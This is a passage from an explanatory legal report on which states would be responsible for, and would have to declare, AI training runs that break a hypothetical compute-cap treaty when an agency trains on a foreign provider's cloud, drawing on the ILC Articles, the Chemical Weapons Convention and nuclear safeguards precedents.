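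Lawyers mostly take that law from the Articles on State Responsibility, which were completed by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, but the UN General Assembly commended them to governments in December 2001 and left open whether to turn them into one. Their authority comes from judges, who use them often. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012), which reprints the Articles with the Commission's commentary, records 154 occasions up to January 2010 on which international courts and similar bodies referred to them. The International Court of Justice has accepted the main ones used here (Articles 4, 8 and 16) as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

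The Articles set the conditions under which a state has broken a duty. The duty itself comes from another source, here the imaginary treaty, because the Articles contain no limits of their own on AI or anything else.

### Two conditions for a breach

Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only when conduct attributable to it breaches an obligation that binds it. The breach does not have to involve harm or bad intent unless the treaty requires them. Australia would break the cap as soon as its training run passed 10²⁶ FLOP, even if the agency deleted the model the next day and nobody was harmed. A state can also commit a breach by failing to act, for example by not making a required declaration.

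Domestic law is no defence under Article 3. The Commission applied this even where a state's own law required the conduct. If the treaty required Britain to declare a data centre, Britain could not excuse its silence by saying that the Official Secrets Act forbade anyone to describe it.

A treaty can replace almost any of these rules between its own parties. For example, it could make each host state responsible for all training on its soil, whoever did it. The three cases below assume that the treaty leaves these rules in place.

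### An agency trains the model itself

In the simplest case, analysts at the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) train the forbidden model themselves and use the cloud as any customer would. Article 4 makes the conduct of a state organ the conduct of the state, and an organ can be any part of government, from a ministry to a town mayor. ASD and GCHQ clearly qualify. The Commission allowed no exception for conduct that looks commercial, so it does not matter that the agency was a paying customer. Nor does it matter who owns the hardware. Australia has therefore broken the treaty, as Britain would have if the analysts had worked for GCHQ.

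Australia would be responsible even if the analysts had disobeyed orders. Article 7 covers officials who exceed their authority while acting in an official capacity. The leading case, decided in 1929, concerned two Mexican officers who tried to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. A French-Mexican commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used the means that came with it. Australia would likewise be in breach if an ASD team used its official access to exceed the cap against the director's instructions.

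American personnel might one day work on the Australian servers, which would make it harder to determine which state was responsible for a breach. When one state lends an official to another, Article 6 attributes the official's conduct to the borrower only while the official acts for the borrower's purposes and under its exclusive direction. If an American analyst on secondment took orders only from ASD, the analyst's conduct would therefore be Australia's. If a team from an American agency logged in to run its own job, its conduct would remain American, and the United States would have broken the cap. If the two governments gave the orders jointly, the run would be the conduct of both.

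### Amazon's staff run the training

Now suppose ASD asks for the model, and engineers at Amazon's local subsidiary write the code, reserve the chips and start the run. The engineers are private employees, and states are not ordinarily responsible for the conduct of private persons.

Article 5 makes an exception for bodies to which a state's own law has given some public power. The Commission's examples include security firms that guard prisoners and railway companies with police powers. A state answers for the railway's policing but not for its ticket sales. Keeping servers running looks more like selling tickets, and an ordinary supply contract is probably not the legal authorisation the Commission had in mind. If Australian law gave the engineers part of ASD's power to intercept communications, Article 5 would cover their use of it. Australia would then answer for them even when they ignored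 instructions, because Article 7 also applies to these bodies.

Article 8 fits the case better. Private persons' conduct counts as the state's if they in fact act on its instructions, under its direction or under its control. If the state gave instructions, the work need not be governmental. ASD told the engineers to carry out the run, so the run counts as Australia's conduct, regardless of the engineers' nationality or who owns their employer.

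Attributing conduct to a state is harder when nobody can prove that the state gave an instruction, because the accuser then has to show control. The International Court of Justice set a high standard for this in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), its judgment on American support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras and helped to choose their targets, so Nicaragua argued that everything they did was American conduct. The Court instead held the United States responsible for its own support, but for the contras' abuses only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place. The contras' dependence on American money and weapons did not prove that Americans had ordered or directed a particular abuse.

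In 1999 the appeal judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser standard in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb on trial for war crimes. They held that "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough. This meant helping to plan and supervise the group's military operations as well as financing and equipping it, but it did not require proof of control over each operation.

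In 2007, the International Court of Justice rejected "overall control", the looser standard for state responsibility. Bosnia had accused Serbia of genocide, including the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica by Bosnian Serb forces that Serbia had supported. The Court required proof that Serbia had given instructions or exercised effective control in each operation where the violations occurred. In its view, the looser standard would make states answer for conduct that was not theirs. It added that the test is the same however grave the wrong, including genocide. The same test would therefore probably apply to a breach of a training cap, unless the treaty expressly set a different one.

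Under the Court's standard, a training run on a cloud could be attributable to no state. Even if ASD vetted every engineer, guarded the doors and paid all the bills, its general power over the site would not make a run Australia's conduct if the engineers used idle chips over a holiday to train a forbidden model for their employer. The run might count as Australia's under the Yugoslav tribunal's standard, though the judges devised that standard for armed groups under military supervision.

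A run can also start lawfully and end in breach. Suppose that ASD orders a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is under the cap, and the engineers extend it by a quarter because the model is still improving. The total of about 1.1 × 10²⁶ exceeds the cap. In such cases the Commission asks whether the excess was incidental to the job or clearly went beyond it. Extending the same run looks incidental, which counts against Australia. Its position would be worse if ASD officers were supervising the run, because a state with effective control is responsible even when people ignore a particular instruction.

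Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for a private run afterwards if it acknowledges and adopts the run as its own, which it can do through actions as well as statements. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice treated the occupation as Iran's own act from when Iran's leaders endorsed it and decided to continue it. If ASD discovered the engineers' holiday run and used the model, other states could argue that Australia had adopted the run. That argument would be harder to win if ASD kept the model secret and never acknowledged where it came from.

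Every version of this case depends on evidence that outsiders are unlikely to have, such as the wording of a classified work order. *Verifying International Agreements on AI (2025)*, a study of how inspectors might check limits on AI, considers it an open problem to tell whether the provider or the customer is to blame, and whether a government was behind a company's violation. Article 8 sets the legal test for both questions but gives no one the right to see the work order.

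### Washington allows the supply

In the last case, ASD trains the model, and the United States knowingly lets American companies supply chips for the training run or an existing model for ASD to build on. Australia is still responsible for the run. Under Article 16, the United States is also responsible for its help if it knew the circumstances that made the run unlawful and the run would have been unlawful for the United States too. The help must contribute significantly to the run but need not be essential.

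The Commission's commentary adds a condition that is not in the article's wording, that the helper must intend to make the breach easier. The United States would rarely want an ally to break a treaty. It would more likely tolerate a breach because it wants the ally to have good intelligence. In that case, the United States would be responsible if knowledge of the breach is enough, but might not be if the helper must intend it. Lawyers disagree about which reading is right, and some treat near-certainty that a breach will follow as a form of intent.

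Governments have accused one another of helping to commit wrongful acts for decades, often over military help between allies. Moynihan (2016), writing for the British think tank Chatham House, cites states that let forces bound for Iraq in 2003 cross their territory or airspace, and states that allegedly assisted American drone strikes. Nolte and Aust, two international lawyers, write that such cases have caused political difficulty for close allies of the United States. When American aircraft flew from British bases to bomb Tripoli in 1986, Libya held Britain partly responsible. Britain replied that the raid was lawful self-defence. It did not dispute the principle that a state can be responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act. An ally accused over a training run might similarly argue that the run was within the treaty's limits.

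The United States may count as having helped only if it took some positive action. In the 2007 genocide judgment, the International Court of Justice said that complicity requires such action, and it saw no real difference between complicity and the aid covered by Article 16. If the National Security Agency gave ASD a model to train further, an American state organ would have acted. An export licence for the chips would also be an act of the American government, though a less direct one. But since the country-by-country licence requirement does not cover the two allies, Nvidia could sell chips to AWS for the Canberra agencies without any American official making a decision. That sale would be hard to call assistance by the United States, even if officials knew about it.

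Timing would limit American responsibility as well. If AWS installed chips in 2027 for speech recognition and ASD used them for a forbidden run in 2030, nobody in Washington could have known of the breach at the time of sale. But an American agency that learned of the run and then helped ASD finish it would be knowingly assisting the breach.

Even a state responsible for helping with a breach normally answers only for its own contribution. But the Commission accepted that if the breach could not have happened without the help, the harm can be attributed to both states. An accuser could reasonably argue that American help was necessary, because AI projects abroad depend so heavily on American-designed processors. To rebut this, the United States would have to show that ASD could have found the computing elsewhere.

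Article 17 would go further and make the United States answer for the whole breach, but only if it directed and controlled Australia in committing it. Having the power to control another state is not enough if that power goes unused. In the 1920s a tribunal refused to hold Britain responsible for a wrong that the South African Republic had done to an American named Brown, because Britain had claimed a form of overlordship there but had not used it to interfere in the matter. Being able to stop chip sales to Australia likewise falls well short of directing and controlling ASD's training programme.

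### When two states are responsible

When several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, Article 47 of the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) lets an injured state pursue any of them, as long as it does not collect more in total than it lost. A state that pays can then seek a share from the others.

Australia, Britain and New Zealand jointly administered the Pacific island of Nauru, where phosphate mining ruined much of the land. Nauru sued only Australia, which objected that the three governments had acted together. In 1992 the International Court of Justice let the case proceed against Australia alone. Australia settled the next year for A$107 million, and Britain and New Zealand later contributed A$12 million each. If ASD and GCHQ jointly trained a forbidden model on one of their clouds, a third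 state could likewise bring its complaint against either the Australian or the British government alone.

A court might not hear a claim against the United States alone for helping Australia. The International Court of Justice will not decide a case if it must first rule on the conduct of an absent state that has not consented. It set this rule in 1954, when it declined to decide a dispute over gold that German forces had taken from Rome, because it would have had to rule on Albania's conduct. Australia would usually have to take part, because American help is wrongful under Article 16 only if Australia's run was wrongful. Other governments could still protest to Washington, and a treaty's own complaints body need not follow the Court's rule.

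### Does Amazon's nationality make the run American?

International law does not hold the United States responsible for whatever AWS does just because AWS is an American company. The Commission explained that international law avoids attributing the conduct of all nationals and companies to their state for two reasons. A state should answer for what it does as an organisation, and people who act on their own account should count as independent of it.

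Courts generally don't attribute a company's conduct to the state, even when the state owns the company. After the 1979 revolution, American companies brought claims against Iran before a special tribunal in The Hague. In one case, Iran's state oil company had taken property belonging to the American drilling firm SEDCO. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct it. Amazon belongs to private shareholders, so there is much less reason to attribute its ordinary business decisions to the American government.

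A company's nationality can still matter because a government may give instructions to its own companies. If an American agency secretly ordered Amazon to use the Australian servers for a forbidden run, Article 8 would attribute the run to the United States. That attribution would rest on the order, so the same order to a Canadian company would have the same effect.

The company itself would probably escape responsibility too, because treaties of this kind put their duties on states. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk (2025)*, a legal study of states' duty to regulate AI, similarly concludes that international human rights law currently does not oblige private companies to take precautions against AI as a threat to human existence. An Australian or American court could punish Amazon if the country's legislature had passed a law against the conduct. At the international level, the other parties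 could hold no one responsible for the engineers' holiday run.

### A state that never joined

Suppose Britain and Australia join the treaty and the United States does not. Under Article 13, a state cannot breach an obligation that does not bind it, so the United States could train a model of any size and supply chips for others to do the same. It would not be responsible for helping Australia breach the treaty either, because Article 16 applies only if the act would also be wrongful for the helper. The Articles make one exception, for a state that coerces another into the breach.

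The treaty would still bind America's allies if the United States did not join. ASD's run would still be Australian conduct in breach of an Australian obligation, even though the company, chips and software came from a country outside the treaty. The same holds if ASD rents servers located in such a country. In 1977 the European Commission of Human Rights considered complaints about Swiss police powers exercised in Liechtenstein, which had not yet joined the European Convention on Human Rights. The Commission allowed the complaints against Switzerland to proceed because the powers were Swiss, exercised under a treaty between the two countries.

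The reverse arrangement leaves a larger gap. If the United States joined and Australia did not, Australia could train the model lawfully, and the United States could supply the computing without breaching Article 16 because it would not be assisting a wrongful act. The treaty could close this gap by forbidding its parties to help anyone exceed the limit. States can owe duties of that sort even when the other country does nothing unlawful. In the *Soering* case of 1989, the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain would breach the European Convention by extraditing a man to the United States, where he risked years on death row. The United States was not a party to the Convention, and the breach would have been Britain's own decision to send him.

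### The duty not to permit

In law, the engineers' holiday run is the conduct of the company alone. But a state can break a duty by letting something happen, and it is then responsible for its own failure. The best-known example is the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 45 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and did not warn the ships. According to the extract in IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016), every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" against the rights of other states.

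Australia and Britain therefore have a duty as hosts that doesn't depend on who runs the job. If Australian officials knew that AWS staff were training a forbidden model near Canberra and let them finish, other parties to the treaty could say that Australia had knowingly allowed its territory to be used to violate their rights. If a country such as Spain hosted a Dutch ministry's computing, it would have the same duty, while the Netherlands would be responsible for the run itself.

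The word "knowingly" protects a host that did not know. The Court said that control of territory does not by itself prove knowledge, but it allowed more use of inference and circumstantial proof because a victim usually cannot gather evidence inside another state. Mines laid close to a watched coast were hard to miss, and an unusual power bill at a guarded data centre might be too. The host would have a much better claim to ignorance if the activity took place on an ordinary public cloud with thousands of customers.

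The Corfu Channel duty concerns territory, so it does not reach the United States as Amazon's home state. No settled rule of general international law obliges a country to stop its companies from doing abroad what a treaty forbids states to do. The treaty would have to create that duty, and its scope would depend on the wording. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 obliges each party to prohibit and prevent nuclear tests at "any place under its jurisdiction or control". The same phrase in an AI treaty would cover server halls in Virginia. It would probably not cover one in Australia, because the United States has legal authority over AWS but the hall is on Australian territory.

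A duty not to permit forbidden training by any person or company within a state's jurisdiction would be much wider. The United States has legal authority over AWS wherever it works, so it could not treat the Australian site as purely Australia's business. This answers the objection about nationality, because the United States would be responsible for its own failure to restrain Amazon without the private company's conduct being attributed to it.

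The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea already imposes a similar duty. States must ensure that companies of their nationality follow the rules when they mine the international seabed. In 2011 the convention's Seabed Disputes Chamber advised that this is a duty of "due diligence". A state must adopt suitable laws and make a real effort to enforce them, and if it does, it is not liable when a company breaks the rules. The United States has never joined the convention, and this model helps little if the home state does not join.

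For AI computing, due diligence would depend on what Washington could lawfully do. The 2007 genocide judgment is a useful guide, although the Court warned that it was interpreting only the Genocide Convention. It found that Serbia had not committed genocide but had violated its obligation to prevent it (Palassis 2017). Serbia's duty arose from its influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and began once it learned, or should have learned, of a serious risk. It then had to use the means reasonably available to it, within the limits of international law. By analogy, the United States could be expected to order AWS to stop, withhold further chips and ask Canberra to intervene, but it would not have to send inspectors into an Australian site without permission.

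Washington could do none of this about a run it didn't know about, and an air gap makes it plausible that it wouldn't know. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using reporting requirements to help attribute violations, reasoning that a cloud provider or host government would often notice a violation before an international inspector did. Reports would also make it harder for either government to plead ignorance. If AWS had to tell the Commerce Department about large runs at foreign sites, even a report nobody read would be evidence against the United States. If Australia forbade its contractors to send reports, the United States could say that it had tried to get them, and Australia would have to explain the refusal.

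A state that only failed to prevent a breach may owe much less than the state that committed it. The user state would have to stop the run and undo it as far as possible, perhaps by deleting the model, and might also owe compensation. Serbia paid Bosnia nothing for failing to prevent the Srebrenica genocide, because the Court could not conclude that action by Serbia would have averted the massacre. A government seeking compensation from Washington would likewise have to show that an American order to AWS would have stopped Australia's run.

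## Who declares a facility when its owner and its host are different countries?

General international law can determine which state is responsible for a breach, but it does not require any state to declare its computing. That duty would depend on how a treaty described the link between a state and a facility. Negotiators have written such descriptions before, for weapons that armies kept abroad and sensitive factories that companies built there.

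The fullest set of rules is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. It bans chemical weapons, requires their destruction and opens ordinary chemical plants to inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague receives members' declarations and sends inspectors.

### What a state owns and what lies in its territory

The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* requires each party to declare the chemical weapons that it "owns or possesses" and those in any place under its "jurisdiction or control". Either condition is enough, so a state must declare its own chemical shells wherever it keeps them, as well as any that someone else, such as a company or a rebel group, keeps on its territory.

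The formula could make two states list the same shells. Suppose country A stores shells at its own military base in country B. A owns the shells, and B has sovereignty over the land. Article III gives B a lighter duty if another state both owns and possesses the weapons and has jurisdiction or control over the place. B must report that the shells are there and arrange with A for a full declaration to reach the OPCW, or explain why it can't. B must also make the "fullest efforts" to have the shells removed within a year.

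The lighter duty does not apply if B's own soldiers hold the shells in B's depot. B then possesses them and must declare them in full, and so must A as the owner.

The same rules cover factories that have made chemical weapons. The state signs a declaration that must give the factory's address, down to the building number, and name its owners and every company, including private ones, that has operated it since 1946.

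Article VI, which covers ordinary chemical plants, leaves out the words "owns or possesses". It requires each party to open to verification the relevant plants on its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction or control. If a German company makes a listed chemical in Texas, the United States, not Germany, declares the plant. AI computing is closer to an ordinary chemical plant than to a weapons factory, since most of its uses are lawful. A treaty that copied Article VI would require nothing from a cloud provider's home state for data centers the provider runs abroad.

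### When inspectors deal with two governments

Under Part I of the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the "inspected State Party" must deal with the inspectors. This is normally the country where the inspection takes place, but if a party has a facility on another country's soil, that party is the inspected one and the other country is the "Host State".

"Host State" here means a country that has another state's facilities on its land. On the natural reading, a private company's factory is not a facility of the company's home state, so having one does not make a country a Host State. If the annex applied to computing, Australia would be the inspected State Party for a server hall that AWS ran near Canberra, and the United States would have no formal role in the inspection.

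Part II of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* divides the work between the two governments. Suppose the Netherlands ran a government laboratory in Spain that was covered by the convention. Paragraph 34 would require the OPCW to notify both governments at the same time. Either government could object in advance to particular inspectors. Under paragraph 19, the Netherlands would have the rights and duties of the inspected state. Dutch officials could, for example, object to irrelevant questions put to the laboratory's staff. Spain would have to let the inspectors in and give them the support they needed to do their work on time.

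The rules are weaker when one of the two countries has not joined the convention. Under paragraph 20, a party with a facility in a non-party's territory must take "all necessary measures" to get inspectors in, including persuading the host government to accept them. If it fails, it must show that it took those measures. The convention can't require more, because the host country isn't bound by it.

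Paragraph 21 covers the reverse situation, a place on a party's territory that a non-party controls. Suppose the United States stayed outside a computing treaty and ran its own server hall on a base in Australia that Australian inspectors could not enter. Australia would have the duties of both an inspected state and a host state. If the United States still refused access, Australia would have to prove that it had tried to obtain it.

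An AWS hall would not qualify for this allowance just because AWS is American. The allowance applies to places under the jurisdiction or control of a non-party state, and a commercial hall in Australia is under Australian jurisdiction. Australia would have the ordinary duty to provide access and could not use a refusal by the US government or AWS as an excuse.

### A state's own nationals abroad

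The convention gives a home state some duties outside its territory. Article VII requires each party to forbid people and companies on its territory, or in other places under its jurisdiction, from doing anything the convention prohibits to states. Each party must also extend its criminal law to its nationals anywhere in the world, but only to "natural persons", meaning human beings.

Under a computing treaty worded like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States would have to make it a crime for an American engineer to run a forbidden training job in Canberra. It would not have to extend that law to Amazon's conduct there, or to an Australian engineer's. A government can choose to go further, as Britain did with its Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which applies abroad to companies incorporated in Britain as well as to British nationals.

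Treaty drafters have long been vague about companies abroad. In *Extra-Territoriality and Weapons Proliferation*, written in 1992 while negotiators were still settling Article VII, Dahlitz thought the vagueness of earlier arms control treaties was at least partly deliberate. The underlying difficulty was that general international law gave governments too little to build on. But Dahlitz also saw states accepting more responsibility in arms control than in other fields, because each state gains if the others' companies obey the rules.

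The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, one of Dahlitz's examples, is much stricter about companies. States are responsible for their national activities in space even when private firms carry them out, and the appropriate state must authorise and continually supervise those firms. A computing treaty modelled on it would require the United States to supervise AWS abroad.

Supervising a company is different from declaring what it does. The clearest precedent for reporting by nationality is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. Each party must notify the others in advance of expeditions by its ships or nationals, expeditions that set out from its territory, and stations that its nationals occupy. If a British expedition sails from Chile, both Britain and Chile must give notice.

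That system suits a continent where governments disagree about who owns the land, so there is often no accepted host to do the reporting. A facility in Canberra has an undisputed host, Australia. A computing treaty could still require the provider's home state to give notice as a check on the host, but this would add a duty that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not impose on the home states of chemical companies.

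### Japan's abandoned weapons in China

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires two states to declare the same chemical weapons when one has abandoned them in the other. The rule covers weapons left after 1 January 1925 without the host country's consent. For example, the Japanese army left large numbers of chemical munitions in China at the end of the Second World War, many of them underground or underwater.

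China, where the weapons are located, must send the OPCW all available information about their location, type, quantity and condition within 180 days of each new find. Japan must also send what it knows. OPCW inspectors check the information and can investigate where the weapons came from. Japan must then provide all the money, experts and equipment needed to destroy them, and China must provide "appropriate cooperation". Neither government disputes this basic division. Japan (2023) calls itself the "Abandoning State Party" and China the "Territorial State Party".

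The work has still gone slowly. Japan's *Report on the Current Status of the ACW Project in China* (2024) counted 127,425 declared items at the end of August 2024, of which Japan had destroyed 105,405. Michii (2026), in *Statement*, Japan's report to the OPCW's Executive Council, gave totals of 183,133 and 149,378 for the end of February 2026. Japan had destroyed almost 44,000 items in 18 months, but teams had found weapons faster, and the number awaiting destruction rose from about 22,000 to about 33,800.

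The original deadline was 2007, with a possible five-year extension, according to China's Foreign Ministry. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that Chinese diplomats at an OPCW conference in November 2026 said Japan had cut the project's budget by 22% that year, had missed four deadlines and might miss a fifth in 2027. They also want Japan to supply accurate information on burial sites and to deal with contaminated soil and water.

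Japan's account places more emphasis on China's role. Japan said that it supplies all the funds but relies on China to choose and build the destruction sites, move the weapons, obtain explosives and guard the stores. The work must also comply with Chinese law. The two governments had spent more than a year discussing plans for three excavation areas without agreeing, and Japan rejected the claim that it alone was to blame for the delay.

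A breach on a foreign cloud could cause a similar dispute. If a Dutch agency trained a forbidden model on Amazon's servers in Spain, a treaty could require both governments to declare the run and the Netherlands to pay for deleting the model and checking the machines. Dutch officials could do little of that work unless Spain and Amazon let them in. The comparison is limited because China never agreed to receive the weapons, whereas a host normally agrees to a data centre. A government that licensed the building and taxed its owner has a weaker case for making the user pay the whole cost.

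### Nuclear safeguards and foreign-owned plants

Nuclear safeguards are the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to confirm that countries are not turning civilian uranium or plutonium into weapons. Countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept these checks through agreements with the agency. The IAEA's *International Treaties Relating to Nuclear Control and Disarmament* (1975) reprints the template for those agreements, document INFCIRC/153.

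Under paragraph 2 of the template, safeguards apply to all the relevant nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities within its territory, under its jurisdiction or "under its control anywhere". Coverage does not depend on ownership, so a uranium plant in Germany comes under Germany's safeguards obligations even if foreigners own the plant and the uranium inside it.

Each state must run a national accounting system for its nuclear material, and the IAEA checks the results with its own measurements. When material crosses a border, responsibility passes from the exporting state to the importing one no later than the shipment's arrival. Both governments therefore have records of the same shipment, and inspectors can compare them.

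Urenco, the uranium enrichment company, is a useful test case because its ownership crosses borders. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970 to develop gas centrifuges together, and the company was founded in 1971. Urenco says it now has four plants, one in each founding country and one at Eunice, New Mexico. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and two German utilities own the rest.

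At the New Mexico plant, the United States is the host relying on a foreign supplier, the reverse of its usual position. The plant is the country's only commercial enrichment capacity, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco to build new US enrichment plant capacity*. Urenco announced in June 2026 that it would expand the plant by nearly 50%, according to Nuclear News' *Urenco to add 2.1 million SWU of enrichment capacity* (2026). Louisiana Energy Services operates the plant, according to Urenco (2020).

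The United States, not the three European governments, deals with the IAEA about this plant. The operator holds an American licence and must report its nuclear material to the American authorities, who handle any reporting to the IAEA. As a state with nuclear weapons, the United States had no duty to accept safeguards, but it volunteered to do so in an agreement that took effect in 1980. Under that agreement, the IAEA can choose sites to inspect from a list of civilian facilities that excludes anything with direct significance for American national security.

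The owners' governments have kept a different job, protecting the centrifuge design, because agents of Pakistan and Iraq stole the technology in the 1970s and 1980s (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). In 1990, before Urenco had an American plant, the three governments and the United States signed the *Agreement regarding Protection of Information transferred into the United States of America* (UK government, 1990), and the Treaty of Washington followed in 1992.

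These arrangements are still in use. In January 2025 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) invited German officials to New Mexico to see the building where centrifuge assembly was restarting. *Invitation to Visit the Urenco, USA Enrichment Facility* (Inverso, 2025) tied the visit to the 1992 treaty and noted that Enrichment Technology USA, an arm of the centrifuge manufacturer, operated the building. The NRC also supervises the plant's own security, and its *Closed Meeting with Urenco USA Regarding Information Security* (2026) announced a meeting with the company for that May.

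Centrifuge secrets also need protection from the international inspectors. Under the standard safeguards agreement, a state can ask the IAEA to study sensitive design documents on the state's premises instead of taking copies to Vienna. In the early 1980s the countries with centrifuge technology, the IAEA and the European nuclear agency Euratom worked out how to inspect centrifuge halls. Inspectors mostly measure the uranium that enters and leaves, and make a limited number of visits to the halls at short notice.

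Under safeguards, then, the host must report, while the technology's owners keep rights to protect it. Washington could seek similar rights over American chips in an Australian cloud, such as the right to visit occasionally to confirm that nobody had copied or resold them. Such visits would not make the United States responsible for declaring the cloud.

### The two models on British or Australian soil

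The table applies the older rules to the two top-secret clouds and to a Dutch ministry that rents Amazon's servers in Spain. It assumes that all the countries have joined the treaty and that it treats servers as the older rules treat plants, weapons or nuclear material.

| Rule | British or Australian top-secret cloud | Dutch ministry on Amazon servers in Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons and the factories that made them | Britain or Australia | Spain, and also the Netherlands if it owns or possesses the servers |
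| Ordinary chemical industry | Britain or Australia | Spain |
| Nuclear safeguards | Britain or Australia | Spain, and arguably also the Netherlands if it controls the work |

Under every rule, Britain would declare the British cloud and Australia the Australian one, because each country both hosts and uses its cloud. The United States does not appear in the table. Amazon may own the machines, but "owns or possesses" in the chemical convention refers to what a state owns, and the American government does not own Amazon's property.

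The United States could declare the chips it supplies. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare past transfers of weapons-making equipment, including who sent it, who received it and where it is now. If the United States reported sending 4,000 chips to Australia and Australia reported receiving 3,500, inspectors would know to look for the other 500. This method could miss some chips, because many American-designed chips are shipped from a factory in Taiwan and may never pass through the United States.

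Nuclear safeguards also have a procedure for secret government work. A state may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use that its commitments allow, such as fuelling a submarine. Paragraph 14 of the standard agreement requires the state to tell the IAEA about the activity, promise not to use the material in a weapon while it is outside safeguards, and keep the IAEA informed of the material's total quantity and composition. The IAEA does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it. Australia has been discussing such an arrangement for the nuclear-powered submarines it plans to acquire with American and British help.

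Australia could declare an intelligence cloud in much the same way. It might report 4,000 H100-equivalents in classified use and promise that no forbidden training would take place on them, without describing the work. But nobody could check that promise while the chips stayed in classified use.

If a computing treaty copied the nuclear system exactly, Britain could leave GCHQ's cloud out altogether, while Australia would have to report at least the size of ASD's. Britain is a nuclear-weapon state, so its safeguards agreement is voluntary and lets it withdraw facilities for reasons of national security.

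### Is the facility the building, the hardware or the use?

All of these rules depend on everyone knowing what the facility is. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapons production facility as any equipment designed, built or used to make the weapons, and any building that houses it.

For ordinary chemical plants, the annex defines three levels, starting with the equipment. A "unit" is the set of equipment that makes or processes a chemical, a "plant" is a fairly self-contained area or building with one or more units, and a "plant site" is a local group of plants under "one operational control". So two companies that run neighbouring plants in an industrial park have separate plant sites.

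The test of operational control could split one data centre into two sites. Suppose an Amazon building in Britain holds 10,000 H100-equivalents, and GCHQ uses 2,000 of them in a locked hall. If Amazon's staff run the whole building, it is one site with 10,000. If GCHQ's staff run the locked hall, there are two sites, with 8,000 and 2,000. A treaty that covered sites above 5,000 would include the hall in the first case but not in the second.

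Because of the word "local", the three data centres that the ABC reported around Australia would be three separate plant sites, even though a single subsidiary ran them all. If each held 4,000 H100-equivalents, all three would fall below a 5,000 threshold despite holding a combined 12,000. The BIS export rule avoids this by counting networked sites together.

Which state must declare a facility also depends on what "facility" means. A treaty that counted buildings would give the duty to the host. One that counted hardware could give it to the state that owned the machines, or to the host if a company owned them. If the facility were the agency's use of the machines, the duty would fall to the user state, wherever the servers stood. In the Aragón example, the definition would determine whether Spain or the Netherlands had to declare.

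A definition based on use would be the hardest to apply. The host can count buildings and the buyer can count chips, but only the people with the usage records know which customer ran a job. Use also changes by the hour, so one rack of chips could translate recordings in the morning, run a weather forecast for another department at noon and train a model overnight.

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with changes of use by counting past use. A factory that made chemical weapons at any time since 1946 is a production facility, even if it has made only fertiliser since then. Applied to a cloud, that rule would make a whole server hall a prohibited facility because of one forbidden training run, including the machines used by other customers.

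### A computing job can move

The comparison with chemical plants is weakest for the training run itself, because a company can move a half-finished run from Canberra to London and continue it there, which it can't do with a chemical reaction. Engineers routinely save a run in a file called a checkpoint, which holds the model and everything else they need to resume. For a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, the file might be about 12 terabytes. A connection of 100 gigabits a second would carry it in about 16 minutes. If the network had no outside link, a courier could carry it on one large disk.

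An agency could therefore split a run between allies. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 20,000 of them need nearly five months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If ASD completed 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in Australia and GCHQ added 5 × 10²⁵ in Britain, the run would total 1.1 × 10²⁶. Neither host would have to declare it if the duty covered only runs above 10²⁶ on the host's own soil.

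Instead of moving the file, two sites can train the same model at the same time if the connection between them is fast enough. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. The common computing environment that Marles wanted with American forces might make joint training easier, although nobody has reported plans for it.

Nuclear safeguards come closer to solving this because uranium also moves between countries. A state must usually give the IAEA advance notice of a large export. Smaller shipments to the same country within three months count together, so an exporter can't avoid giving notice by dividing a large consignment. A treaty could likewise require states to add up the computing used for a model across all sites.

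The rest of the nuclear method fails because checkpoints can be copied. Nuclear inspectors check whether a plant's current stock equals its starting stock plus receipts minus shipments. A plant that started with 1,000 kilograms, received 500 and shipped 450 should have 1,050. If inspectors find only 1,040, someone has to explain the missing 10. A checkpoint copied from Canberra to London is still in Canberra, so no shortage would reveal the transfer.

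A training run also leaves no physical trace. Chemical inspectors can take samples, and residue may show what a plant made, but chips used for training are no different afterwards from chips that have spent the month searching documents. An inspector who arrived later would depend on logs that the people under inspection wrote and could have deleted.

Counting chips remains possible when a job moves from Canberra to London, because the chips stay where they are. Moving thousands of chips takes weeks and interrupts the work. Australia and Britain could still disagree about which of them should declare the job, even if each declared its chips accurately.

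## How have treaties counted weapons that allies share or station abroad?

Chips stay in one place long enough to count, but a treaty limiting them would need a rule for hardware that one country supplies and another hosts. Arms control negotiators faced this problem with American tanks in Germany and British submarines that carry American-made missiles. Space lawyers faced a similar one when two or more countries launched a satellite together.

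### Tanks with two ceilings

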